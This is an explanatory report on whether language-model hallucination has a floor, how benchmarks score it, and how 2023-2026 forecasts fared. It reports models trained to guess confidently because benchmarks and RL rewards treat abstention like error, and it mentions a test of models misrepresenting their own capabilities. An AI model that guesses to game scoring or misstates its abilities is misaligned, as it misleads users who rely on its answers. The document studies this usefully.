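The capabilities index has a similar weakness, since the spacing between its scores depends on the assumed S-curve. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a new fitting method that estimates uncertainty better, but the spacing still depends on that curve. The acceleration appears on several measures and coincides with a known change in training, which strengthens the case that it is real. But the measures aren't independent, because they all rely heavily on mathematics and programming.

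This overlap is the most serious problem in forecasting reasoning in general. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, and most benchmarks consist of such problems. Epoch AI's fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at those tasks and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not concentrated on in training. But the data covered only about a year before reasoning models, so a change in pace would have been hard to detect.

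Models look less capable on real work than on benchmarks. Hong tested six models, including the two at the top of the index, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard expected of an employee. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons at 80% success extrapolated from index scores with figures OpenAI and Google had published about their internal work. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation implied.

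One reply, which Naam lists among the criticisms, is that some real tasks are impossible. If 15% of tasks can't be done, a model has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, which it may manage only on very short tasks. The 80% horizon can then stay low while the model improves a great deal. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. That is rapid progress on real work, though the success rate is well below what benchmarks suggest.

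Tasks that call for judgement are even harder to track. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. But METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while models a year earlier were clearly below it. People have to grade this work by hand, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

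## Why do models hallucinate, and is there a floor?

A base model (one that has only been pretrained) will state some falsehoods even if every sentence in its training data is true. For certain kinds of facts, researchers can prove a minimum rate. No such minimum applies to a finished chatbot, because it can say "I don't know". Chatbots still guess, partly because most benchmarks give full marks for a lucky guess and none for "I don't know".

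### Writing is at least as hard as judging

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make the main argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They start with judging whether a statement is valid, a task that seems easier than writing. Half of the statements come from the training data, which they assume is free of errors. The other half are plausible falsehoods picked at random.

Any language model can act as a judge, because it gives every statement a probability. If E is the number of plausible false statements, the rule is to call a statement valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/E. The theorem links this judge's mistakes to the falsehoods the same model produces when it writes:

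error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements, so V/E is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, as with a birthday, which has 364 wrong dates and one right one. The last term, δ (delta), measures miscalibration, the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and the share of real text those statements make up. If δ and V/E are negligible, a model that misjudges 10% of statements will write falsehoods at least 20% of the time.

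The judge can make two kinds of error, and both give the factor of 2. In the first, the model gives a false statement a probability above 1/E. That statement makes up only 1/(2E) of the judging task, so the model writes it at least twice as often as it appears there. In the second, the model gives true statements a probability below the threshold. A calibrated model gives all statements below the threshold about as much total probability as they have in real text. The true ones can account for a probability of at most V/E, so most of the rest goes to false statements. The factor of 2 arises again because true statements are only half of the judging task.

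A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, and the theorem allows for this through δ. If abstentions make up 5% of the training text and 100% of the model's output, δ is 0.95 and the minimum disappears. But such a model would predict text very badly. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because whenever δ is not zero, scaling the probabilities above the threshold up or down would reduce the loss. Consistent with this, OpenAI's 2023 tests of GPT-4 found that the base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that reinforcement learning made it less so.

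This kind of calibration is different from what a user wants. A chatbot that declines to answer whenever it is uncertain may identify its own limits very well, yet have a large δ because abstentions are far more common in its output than in its training text.

### Facts that appear once

Base models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns they can learn, whereas facts such as birthdays follow no pattern. The minimum error rate for such facts depends on the singleton rate, which is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data divided by the number of training examples.

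Suppose a training set contains ten statements about birthdays. Five give Albert Einstein's, three give Marie Curie's, and the other two give those of two different people who appear nowhere else. The singleton rate is 20%. Alan Turing found that this rate is a good estimate of the chance that the next statement will be about someone new. If a calibrated base model were asked about people in the same proportions, about 20% of the questions would therefore be about someone unfamiliar, and any date it gave for those people would have a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

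Better training can't improve a model's odds of guessing an unseen person's birthday. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) proves this by treating the date as if it were drawn at random after training, since the training data contain no information about it.

The full bound holds with at least 99% probability:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

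Here s is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples, and E is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The error rate is a share of all responses, including abstentions. With a singleton rate of 20%, 364 wrong dates per person and perfect calibration, the minimum error rate depends on N as follows.

| Training examples (N) | Deduction for sample size | Minimum error rate |
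|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 11.8 points | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 1.5 points | 18.0% |
| 1 billion | 0.5 points | 18.9% |

With only ten examples, the deduction would exceed 100 points, so the obituary example only illustrates the idea. The bound is nearly exact for large N. The theorem also describes a calibrated method whose error rate would be at most 20.1% at 100 million examples.

Collecting more text may not lower the singleton rate much. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) points out that in many kinds of data, a constant share of items appears exactly once, even as the dataset grows. A larger web crawl adds second mentions of some obscure people but also first mentions of others.

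Miao and Kearns tested the bound, and their experiments largely confirmed the relationship between hallucination, singletons and calibration, according to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the revised version of the argument published in *Nature*.

Singletons don't explain every hallucination. Models have often invented books and articles, but most real publications appear many times online, on authors' websites, in CVs and in other people's references, so the bound for them should be close to zero. Kalai and colleagues suggest the cause is a poor model, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

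Errors in counting letters also come from poor models. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The model receives the word as tokens such as "EEP" and "SEE", not as individual letters. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 spelled the word out first and got the right answer, 1. Errors of this type can disappear as models improve, but even a better model can't work out a birthday it has never seen.

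### Why post-training doesn't stop the guessing

Post-training could in principle teach a model to decline to answer whenever it lacks a fact. But Kalai and colleagues argue that developers choose models and training methods by their benchmark scores, and that most benchmarks reward guessing.

Under plain accuracy scoring, a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer or an abstention earns 0. A guess with a 50% chance of being right earns 0.5 on average. Even a one-in-a-hundred guess beats abstaining. To discourage guesses below some confidence level t, a benchmark can deduct t/(1 − t) points for each error. If t is 0.75, an error costs 3 points, and the 50% guess earns 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −1. (The 2025 paper gives this penalty as 2, but its formula gives 3, the figure in the *Nature* version.)

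| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −0.80 | −2.60 | −8.00 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.00 | −1.00 | −4.00 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.00 | −1.50 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

Abstaining earns 0 in every column, so guessing pays only when the chance of being right is above t.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has another AI model grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Its instructions suggest 5 or 6 for a fair reply that contains hallucinations, and 3 or 4 for one that doesn't help the user. "I don't know" would probably fall in the lower range.

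Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers can create the same incentive. Under the reward DeepSeek used for R1, abstentions and wrong answers both score 0. Suppose a model attempts a question 16 times, abstaining eight times, guessing wrong seven times and guessing right once. The correct guess gets an advantage of 3.87, and each abstention or wrong guess gets −0.26. Training then makes the correct guess more likely and abstaining less likely.

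Penalizing errors can change how models rank, as two OpenAI models show. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, o4-mini got 20.6% of the questions right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and only 20.8% wrong, because it declined to answer most questions. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, but if each right answer earned 1 point and each wrong answer lost 1, it would score −0.56 per question, against −0.05 for GPT-5-mini.

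This example also counts against the strongest version of the argument, that benchmark scores force developers to ship models that guess. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it scored worse on this accuracy measure. Benchmarks still put cautious models at a disadvantage, and how much that matters depends on how closely customers and managers watch the leaderboards.

Web search and retrieval reduce the number of questions a model has to guess at, but if a search finds nothing useful, accuracy scoring still rewards a guess.

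### Would different scoring help?

Kalai and colleagues want each question in the established benchmarks to state a penalty for wrong answers, so that a model can adjust to it. They argue that a new hallucination test would have little influence while hundreds of other tests continue to reward guessing. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, predicts that models "will keep learning to guess" if the main scoreboards keep rewarding it. If the scoreboards change, OpenAI expects developers to adopt more of the methods that already reduce hallucination. Neither prediction includes a number or a date, so a modest fall in hallucination rates would not confirm or refute either one.

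The 2026 paper tests part of this argument, namely whether stating the penalty makes a cautious method score better. The method asks a model the same question twice and has it compare its two answers, then gives the first answer if they agree and abstains if they don't. The researchers tried this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, all since superseded.

Without a stated penalty, the method lowered the accuracy of all four models. For Gemini 3 Pro, right answers fell from 71% to 61% of all questions, while wrong answers fell from about 28% to 9%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method even though it removed two-thirds of the errors. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the method improved the scores of all four models at every penalty tested, including zero.

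The result at zero penalty is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers changed the method for that case. When the two answers disagreed, the model picked the better one instead of abstaining. The results with penalties are more informative. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the method, so a program that always printed "I don't know" would have beaten them. The models abstained more often as the stated penalty rose, but not nearly often enough to avoid negative scores.

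The experiment shows that scoring can change which method looks best, but not that developers would train differently or that a model trained on questions with stated penalties would stay cautious when a user mentions none. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely specify how confident an answer should be.

### Proofs that hallucination is inevitable

Two earlier papers have titles that seem to rule out a model free of hallucinations. Their assumptions leave several ways out.

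The 2023 paper introduced the bound for facts seen once, which covers arbitrary facts such as who ate a tuna sandwich at which restaurant last Tuesday. If half of the posts about such lunches appear exactly once in the training data, a calibrated model should invent about half of the similar posts it generates. Kalai and Vempala assume that each document contains at most one such fact, that all these facts are true, and that the model writes without a prompt. They also need a regularity condition, which prevents a few unseen facts from being much more probable than the others.

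Kalai and Vempala state that their bound doesn't make hallucination inevitable. A model can escape the bound by abstaining, which breaks calibration, or by using retrieval. They note that looking facts up in a database can help even if the database is built entirely from the training data. Narrower questions can also avoid the problem. If a user asks for a summary of a supplied document, software can in principle check each claim against the document and remove those without support. Unsupported claims in a summary like this have no statistical minimum, although distracting passages in a long document can still cause them.

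*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) uses a different argument that doesn't depend on calibration or rare facts. It assumes that every question has exactly one correct output, given by a function a computer could calculate. It defines a model as hallucinating if, at every stage of training, the model's output differs from the correct one on at least one question.

The proof uses a table with a row for every model at every stage of training and a column for every possible question. It defines the correct answer to the first question as something other than the first model's output, the correct answer to the second question as something other than the second model's output, and so on down the diagonal. Every model in the table is therefore wrong at least once. In a variation of the proof, every model is wrong on infinitely many questions.

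The mathematics is sound, but the proof defines the truth so that it contradicts the models, whereas real facts such as birthdays don't change in response to what a model writes. Xu and colleagues conclude that real models must hallucinate because the proof's formal world is part of the real one. That shows only that each model fails on some conceivable task, possibly one that nobody cares about.

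Infinitely many errors can also be a tiny share of the answers people see. In the variation, the model in row k may be right on the first k questions and wrong on all later ones. Suppose half of all users ask the first question, a quarter ask the second, an eighth ask the third, and so on. A model that gets only the first 20 right is then wrong for about one user in a million. Suzuki, He and colleagues take this statistical view in their reply, *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025).

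Under Xu and colleagues' formal definition, "I don't know" is a hallucination unless it is the one correct output. In their discussion, however, they count refusals as safe, but add that a model that answers any question outside its training data will hallucinate in some possible world. Kalai and colleagues give a simple counterexample for the actual world. A program with a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers could give the chemical symbol for gold, add 3 and 8, and say "I don't know" to everything else.

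Xu and colleagues say their proof does not cover retrieval, because retrieval supplies information about the truth that the model didn't get from training examples. Restricting the questions can also avoid the proof's limit, since a model may learn one simple function perfectly even if it can't learn all functions. Some narrow tasks remain impossible, such as listing every 40-letter string that uses only A and B, which no current model could do because the list would have about 1.1 trillion entries. But a model that said it couldn't write the list would not be hallucinating in the ordinary sense.

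Later theory has mostly clarified the trade-offs. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) assumes an open world, where a model can always meet something its training didn't cover. The model can still abstain, but it has to notice that the situation is new. Kalai and colleagues' 2025 paper reviews proofs that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid outputs or leave out some valid ones, as a cautious chatbot does.

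In *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) study programs that see valid strings from an unknown language and must produce new ones. They prove that allowing errors to continue forever, even if they become increasingly rare, lets a program handle collections of languages that it otherwise couldn't, and that higher permitted error rates allow still more collections. But these results concern uncountable collections, which are too large to list. Earlier work had shown that for any countable collection, a program can eventually stop making errors. All possible computer programs can be listed, so any set of languages that computers can check is countable. The new results therefore set no floor on errors for these languages, though a program could take a very long time to stop making them.

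### How one model declines

For abstention to work, a model needs some internal signal of when it lacks the information to answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes such a signal in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024.

The researchers found that the model declined to answer by default, because internal features that lead to replies such as "I can't answer that" were active unless other features suppressed them. When a question was about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features that respond to familiar names suppressed this default, so the model answered. The default stayed on for a question about Michael Batkin, an invented name, and the model declined.

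To test whether these features caused the behaviour, the researchers artificially activated the ones for known answers and asked about Batkin again. The model then claimed fairly consistently that Batkin played chess. Anthropic thinks some ordinary hallucinations happen in a similar way, when a model recognises a name but knows little else about the person. The familiar name suppresses the default, and the model makes up an answer.

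If this is right, the dangerous cases are obscure details about well-known people. A politician may appear in thousands of documents, only one of which gives a date of birth, so the birthday is a singleton. A model that relies on familiarity with the name would then guess the date, even though the statistical bound applies to singletons.

Anthropic's method captured only part of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and the finding may not apply to newer models. Still, the finding shows that a model can have a specific internal mechanism for declining to answer, which training could improve.

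### Which floors bind?

The singleton bound sets a floor on the hallucination rate of a base model that answers from memory about facts without a pattern. Neither a larger model nor a better training algorithm can get below it while the model stays calibrated. Only training data that repeat the rare facts would lower it. Xu and colleagues' result also covers base models, but it gives no error rate for the questions people actually ask.

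A deployed system has no comparable floor. Suppose users ask 1,000 questions about birthdays, and the model has learned 800 of the answers but never seen the other 200. If it always answers, it will get about 199 wrong, or 20% of all questions. If it declines 90% of the questions whose answers it hasn't learned, it will get about 20 wrong, or 2%. If it also declines 5% of the questions it could have answered, it loses 40 right answers, and its accuracy falls from 80% to 76%. But if each right answer earns 1 point and each error loses 3, its score is still higher than if it always answered, at 700 instead of 204.

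Accuracy has a ceiling below 100% because some questions have no answer that a model could find, even with search. That ceiling puts a floor on hallucination only if the system has to answer every question. A model also doesn't have to know more to hallucinate less. In OpenAI's example, a small model that knows no Māori can simply decline a question in Māori, while a model that knows some has to determine how confident it should be in its answer.

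Theory therefore doesn't rule out deployed models' hallucination rates approaching zero. But a forecast that they will do so should also state what share of questions the models will answer, because a developer can reach zero by making a model decline everything.

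## Are hallucination rates falling?

The best models now give far fewer wrong answers to hard factual questions than the best models did a year ago. On the AA-Omniscience benchmark, the leading model got 31% of the questions wrong in November 2025 and 12% in December 2026, even though the questions had become harder. But the leading model's hallucination rate, as the benchmark defines it, rose from 48% to 57%, because it excludes questions the model answers correctly.

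### What the tests count

Vectara, which sells software for searching company documents, asks models to summarise a document without adding anything. A second AI model checks each summary against the document, and the hallucination rate is the share of summaries that fail. The Day After AI's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Hits 0.7% Hallucination Rate* reports that the two best models had rates of 0.6% and 0.7% in October 2025. Rates can be this low because the document contains all the facts the model needs. By May 2026 Vectara had moved to a new dataset, according to CodingFleet's *AI model hallucination rates 2026* (2026), so comparing newer models' rates with the old ones doesn't show whether the newer models are better.

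OpenAI's SimpleQA and PersonQA instead test how well a model answers questions from memory. PersonQA asks for publicly available facts about people. For both benchmarks, OpenAI reports the share of questions the model gets right and the share it gets wrong. The model declines to answer most of the rest.

AA-Omniscience, from Artificial Analysis, also measures recall, but its hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get right. The rate therefore measures how often a model that lacks the answer gives a false one anyway, rather than how often a user will receive a false answer.

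### How AA-Omniscience works

The original version of *AA-Omniscience* had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). A program built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, reworded or removed ambiguous ones, and filtered them for difficulty by testing them on models from several companies. One draft question asked which case had addressed remoteness of damage in contract law. The program narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020, so that only one answer would be right.

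Models get no search or other tools. They are told to give only the answer and that admitting they don't know is better than answering incorrectly, so a model that guesses is not following its instructions.

Another AI model sorts the answers into four groups. One question asks for the heating value of a type of coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that the model would need to check a table counts as no attempt. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted answers, then

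accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it runs from −100 to 100. Subtracting it from a model's accuracy gives the percentage of wrong answers. A model that never answered would score 0, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models in the original paper. Every model tested attempted at least 42% of the questions.

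The questions are all in English, and Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that having GPT-5 write them might favour related models. They also chose questions that were hard for 2025 models, so the error rates are probably much higher than those users see in everyday conversations.

### A year of results

The table covers some of the leading models. Where Artificial Analysis published accuracy and the hallucination rate, I calculated the share of wrong answers from those. Otherwise, I subtracted the net score from accuracy.

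| Results from | Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | 49% | 81% | −10 |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | 31% | 48% | 5 |
| March 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 40% | about 90% | 16 |
| March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 22% | 49% | 33 |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 65% | 22% | 64% | 43 |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 73% | 43 |
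| December 2026 (version 1.1) | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 57% | 67 |

The March figures come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, the August figures from a later copy of that leaderboard, and the last row from the company's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026).

The share of wrong answers fell in two steps. Google cut it from 40% to 22% between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while accuracy hardly changed. Over the next six months, the leading models' accuracy rose by 12 points, but their share of wrong answers stayed at 22% to 24% because the new right answers mostly replaced abstentions. The second drop came with Claude Fable 5.2, which halved the share of wrong answers.

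The last row isn't strictly comparable with the others, because Artificial Analysis changed the test in October 2026. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 1.1 has 3,000 questions. The company removed saturated questions and the 600 it had published, corrected faulty ones, added new ones and changed the grading model. Most models score lower on the new version, so the change probably hides some of the progress since 2025.

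Small differences between the earlier rows mean little. Claude Fable 5 had a net score of 40 at its launch in June (Artificial Analysis, 2026) and 43 in August. Between those dates, Artificial Analysis (2026) updated the grading of several tests, including this one, and scores rose slightly.

### Why the two rates have different winners

Claude Fable 5.2 gets about 79 of every 100 questions right and 12 wrong, and abstains or gives a partial answer on the other 9. It is wrong on 12% of all questions, but on 57% of the 21 it doesn't get right. Both published scores are rounded, so the 57% could be from about 51% to 63%.

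A model's hallucination rate can rise just because the model has learned more. The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5 both got 22% of the questions wrong, but Fable 5 answered ten more in every hundred correctly. This made its denominator smaller, so its rate was 64%, compared with 49% for Gemini. Most users would prefer Fable 5 because it gave more right answers without making more errors.

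Artificial Analysis (2026) found a similar pattern in Claude Fable 5.1, which attempted 93.4% of the questions. Its accuracy of 67.2% was a record at the time, but its hallucination rate was 72.6%, up from 63.6% for Fable 5. The extra right and wrong answers cancelled out, so the net score stayed level.

Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a hallucination rate of about 4%, so it gets at most 4% of all questions wrong. But its net score is no higher than 64, since three versions of Fable 5.2 take the top places with 67, 65 and 64. Its accuracy therefore can't be much above 65%. Argon trails Fable 5.2 by at least 13 points in accuracy because it declines so many questions.

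Which model is more useful depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a right answer gains one point and a wrong answer loses one, Fable 5.2 scores higher. If a wrong answer loses three points, Fable 5.2 scores 79 − 3 × 12 = 43, and Argon scores higher as long as it gets about half of the questions right. A lawyer checking citations might prefer Argon, and someone preparing for a quiz might prefer Fable 5.2.

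A low hallucination rate can also come from knowing very little. In December, LFM3-1.7B had the third-lowest rate, 8%, with only 1.7 billion parameters. In September, a model with about a billion parameters had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, 1%. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate in November 2025, which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) gives as 28% in one place and 26% in another, yet it got only 16% of the questions right and about 22% wrong.

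Readers easily confuse the denominators of hallucination rates. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes the rate as wrong answers divided by total answers. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* gives that model's rate as 88%. By the first article's description, nearly nine in ten of the model's answers would be false, but the true share was about four in ten.

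The definition also gives developers a strange incentive, because a model can score lower on Artificial Analysis' overall Intelligence Index after learning to answer more questions correctly. Accuracy makes up 10% of the index, and 100% minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5%. Suppose Fable 5.2 learned the answers to 1% of the test's questions, all of which it now declines. Its accuracy would rise to 80%, adding 0.10 points to the index, but its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 60%, subtracting 0.14. Replacing wrong answers with right ones would improve both measures.

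### The rise in 2025

Concern that reasoning models hallucinate more increased in April 2025, when OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini. The system card, OpenAI's safety report on the two models, compared them with the older o1 on PersonQA. The last three columns below are calculated from the first two, assuming that a model abstained on every question it answered neither correctly nor incorrectly.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong among attempts | Wrong among questions not answered correctly |
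|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 25% | 30% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 36% | 80% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 57% | 75% |

The hallucination rate rose 1.4-fold to 2.7-fold from o1 to o3, depending on the denominator. OpenAI observed that o3 makes more claims overall, and so more accurate and more inaccurate ones, and called for more research into the cause. Compared with o1, o3's share of right answers was 12 percentage points higher and its share of wrong answers was 17 points higher. If a right answer earned one point and a wrong answer lost one, o1 would have scored 31 per 100 questions and o3 would have scored 26.

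The rise didn't continue on every measure. In August 2025 OpenAI announced that when GPT-5 reasoned before answering, its responses were about 80% less likely than o3's to contain a factual error. That comparison used typical ChatGPT requests with web search on. Without search, GPT-5 got about half of the much harder AA-Omniscience questions wrong. Guessing was still a problem in 2026, when *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* reported that GPT-5.5 did very well on knowledge tests but was more likely than its competitors to give wrong answers confidently.

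In September, GPT-6 Astra had the highest net score on AA-Omniscience, 44, with an accuracy of at most about 65%. It therefore got at most about 22% of the questions wrong, less than half GPT-5's share a year earlier.

OpenAI also reports that Astra scored 4.2% on an internal hallucination benchmark, against 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The benchmark isn't defined in the launch announcement and may not measure factual recall. The announcement lists it under alignment, and elsewhere describes a test in which Astra was three times less likely than Sol to misrepresent its own capabilities. The ratio of 12.2 to 4.2 is 2.9, so the two results may well come from the same test. If so, the lower score means that Astra describes its own capabilities more accurately, but doesn't show whether it makes fewer errors about facts such as birthdays or court cases.

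### Why wrong answers became rarer

Jackson and colleagues found that among models with downloadable weights, accuracy rose clearly with size, but larger models didn't consistently have lower hallucination rates. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, had a better net score than versions of the larger Chinese model Kimi K2 because it guessed less.

Most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4.1 to Claude Fable 5.2 came from greater knowledge. The net score rose by 62 points, 43 from more right answers and 19 from fewer wrong ones. Wrong answers also fell because of greater knowledge, which left Fable 5.2 with fewer questions to guess at. When it didn't have the right answer, it was more likely than Opus 4.1 to give a wrong one instead of declining to answer. These figures are approximate because the test changed, but Artificial Analysis also attributed Fable 5's lead in June mainly to higher accuracy.

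Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro answered about as many questions correctly as Gemini 3 Pro, but it abstained more often and gave 18 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions. The most likely cause is a change in post-training, because a better base model would normally have raised accuracy too. This is the best public evidence that developers can greatly reduce guessing within one model generation while losing almost no correct answers.

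The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Opus 5's net score was 7 points higher than its predecessor's, but its hallucination rate rose 14 points to 50% because it answered more often when uncertain.

The effect of reasoning is less clear. The jump from o1 to o3 suggests that reasoning training can encourage guessing, as we would expect if it rewards right answers and treats abstentions like errors. But longer reasoning alone doesn't seem to do harm. Raising Fable 5.2's effort setting from high to maximum increases its accuracy from 77% to 79% and its net score from 64 to 67, so the share of wrong answers falls slightly. The rewards used in training probably matter more than the length of reasoning.

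Search helps most with facts that a model never learned or that have changed since its training. Google DeepMind (2025) found that Gemini 3 Pro made 55% fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro on its FACTS tests when both could search, and 35% fewer when both had to rely on memory. These figures show that Google's models improved faster at using search than at recall, but they don't show how many errors search prevents. GPT-5's results with and without search don't show this either, because the questions were so different. AA-Omniscience excludes search, so it won't measure any progress that comes from better tools.

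### How the forecasts turned out

Only one of the well-known forecasts from 2023 and 2024 came with a number. In June 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the startup Inflection AI, wrote on X that hallucinations would be "largely eliminated by 2025". He gave the number only after the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, offered to bet $25,000 against the claim. Marcus reported that Suleyman's definition of "largely eliminated" still allowed a model to be wrong 20% of the time. Crovitz quotes the exchange in *AI gets accurate*.

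By that standard, the forecast came true on some tests and failed on others. The best hallucination rates on Vectara's test were below 1% in 2025, and o1, released in full in December 2024, got 16% of PersonQA wrong. But o3 got 33% wrong a few months later, and the best-scoring model on AA-Omniscience was at 31% in November 2025. Fable 5.2 has since got below 20%, about a year after the deadline even on a generous reading. A model could also have met the standard at any time by declining most questions. The forecast was wrong in the ordinary sense of "largely eliminated".

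Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a vaguer forecast in Delhi the same month. O'Brien (2023), in *Tech experts are starting to doubt that ChatGPT and A.I. ‘hallucinations’ will*, quotes him as expecting to get the problem "to a much, much better place" in a year and a half or two years, after which "we won't still talk about these". Basheer (2023), in *“We Will Fix the Hallucination Problem,” Says Sam Altman*, reports a stronger version, in which he promises to "fix" the problem in a year or two.

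The period ended in June 2025, two months after o3 came out. People were still talking about hallucinations, and OpenAI published a paper on their causes that September. Models had improved since 2023, but Altman's claim about a "much better place" is too vague to score because he didn't specify a test or an amount of improvement.

Raza Habib, who co-founded the AI startup Humanloop, made a more technical argument in April 2024. He told Fortune that models are well calibrated before developers train them on human preferences, and that this training undoes the calibration. In his view, developers therefore only had to preserve what the models had already learned. Asked how long this would take, he answered "within a year." That date was wrong, since o3 still hallucinated when OpenAI released it exactly one year later. His argument has held up better, because Gemini 3.1 Pro's results suggest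 that a model can abstain much more often without learning more facts. Habib also thought that models could be useful without hallucination being solved, and that some invention helps with creative work.

Traders on a play-money prediction market were more cautious. In November 2025 they put the probability of "yes" at 8% on the question *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2025?*, though by then the year was nearly over and the question's creator would decide what counted as "fixed".

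Marcus's own forecast was much easier to get right, because a single false statement would have been enough to confirm it. In GZERO Media's *Is it possible to create artificial intelligence that doesn't lie?* (September 2023), Marcus predicted that GPT-5 would keep hallucinating if it was "just a bigger version trained on more data", and that the same would be true of GPT-6. Both models hallucinate. GPT-5 got about half of the AA-Omniscience questions wrong, and Astra's published scores imply that it got at least 6% wrong. But the forecast's condition wasn't met, since OpenAI also trained both models to reason.

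At the end of 2025 Marcus wrote that GPT-5 "didn't solve hallucinations" and counted 16 of 17 high-confidence predictions for the year as correct. Marcus's predictions for 2026 didn't mention hallucination, so they can't be checked against the large fall in wrong answers that followed.

The linguist Emily Bender told O'Brien in 2023 that the problem "isn't fixable". Bender also expected that even if developers made models right more often, the remaining errors would be more obscure and therefore harder for readers to notice. The first claim fits the results so far, since even the best models still make errors. These benchmarks don't test the second, because they record whether an answer is wrong but not whether a reader would notice.

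## Does training on images, sound and video change the outlook?

Multimodal models became much better at visual tasks in 2026, but experiments that year found that training on images improved reasoning about text only slightly. Images also give models new ways to hallucinate, and video fills a context window quickly.

### Turning pictures and sound into tokens

Text tokens come from a fixed list of words and word pieces. Developers can make a similar list for images by training a program to learn a "codebook" of typical fragments. The program replaces each part of an image with the number of the closest entry. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023) turned each image into 1,024 tokens from a codebook of 8,192 entries. They encoded speech at 50 tokens a second, so a minute of speech took 3,000 tokens, while a 125-word transcript of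 it would take about 170.

Other models don't use a codebook. Software cuts the image into small squares, and one layer of the model converts the colour values in each square into a list of numbers, the same length as the list for a text token. Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, used images of 224 × 224 pixels and squares of 14 × 14, which gives 16 rows of 16 squares, or 256 tokens per image.

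Models usually process video as a series of still images. Epoch AI's screen-recording example assumes two images a second at 250 tokens each. At that rate, a million-token window holds about 33 minutes of video. At 1,024 tokens an image, it would hold only about 8 minutes. Epoch AI warns that screens full of text may need more than 250 tokens.

### Adding vision later or training on everything

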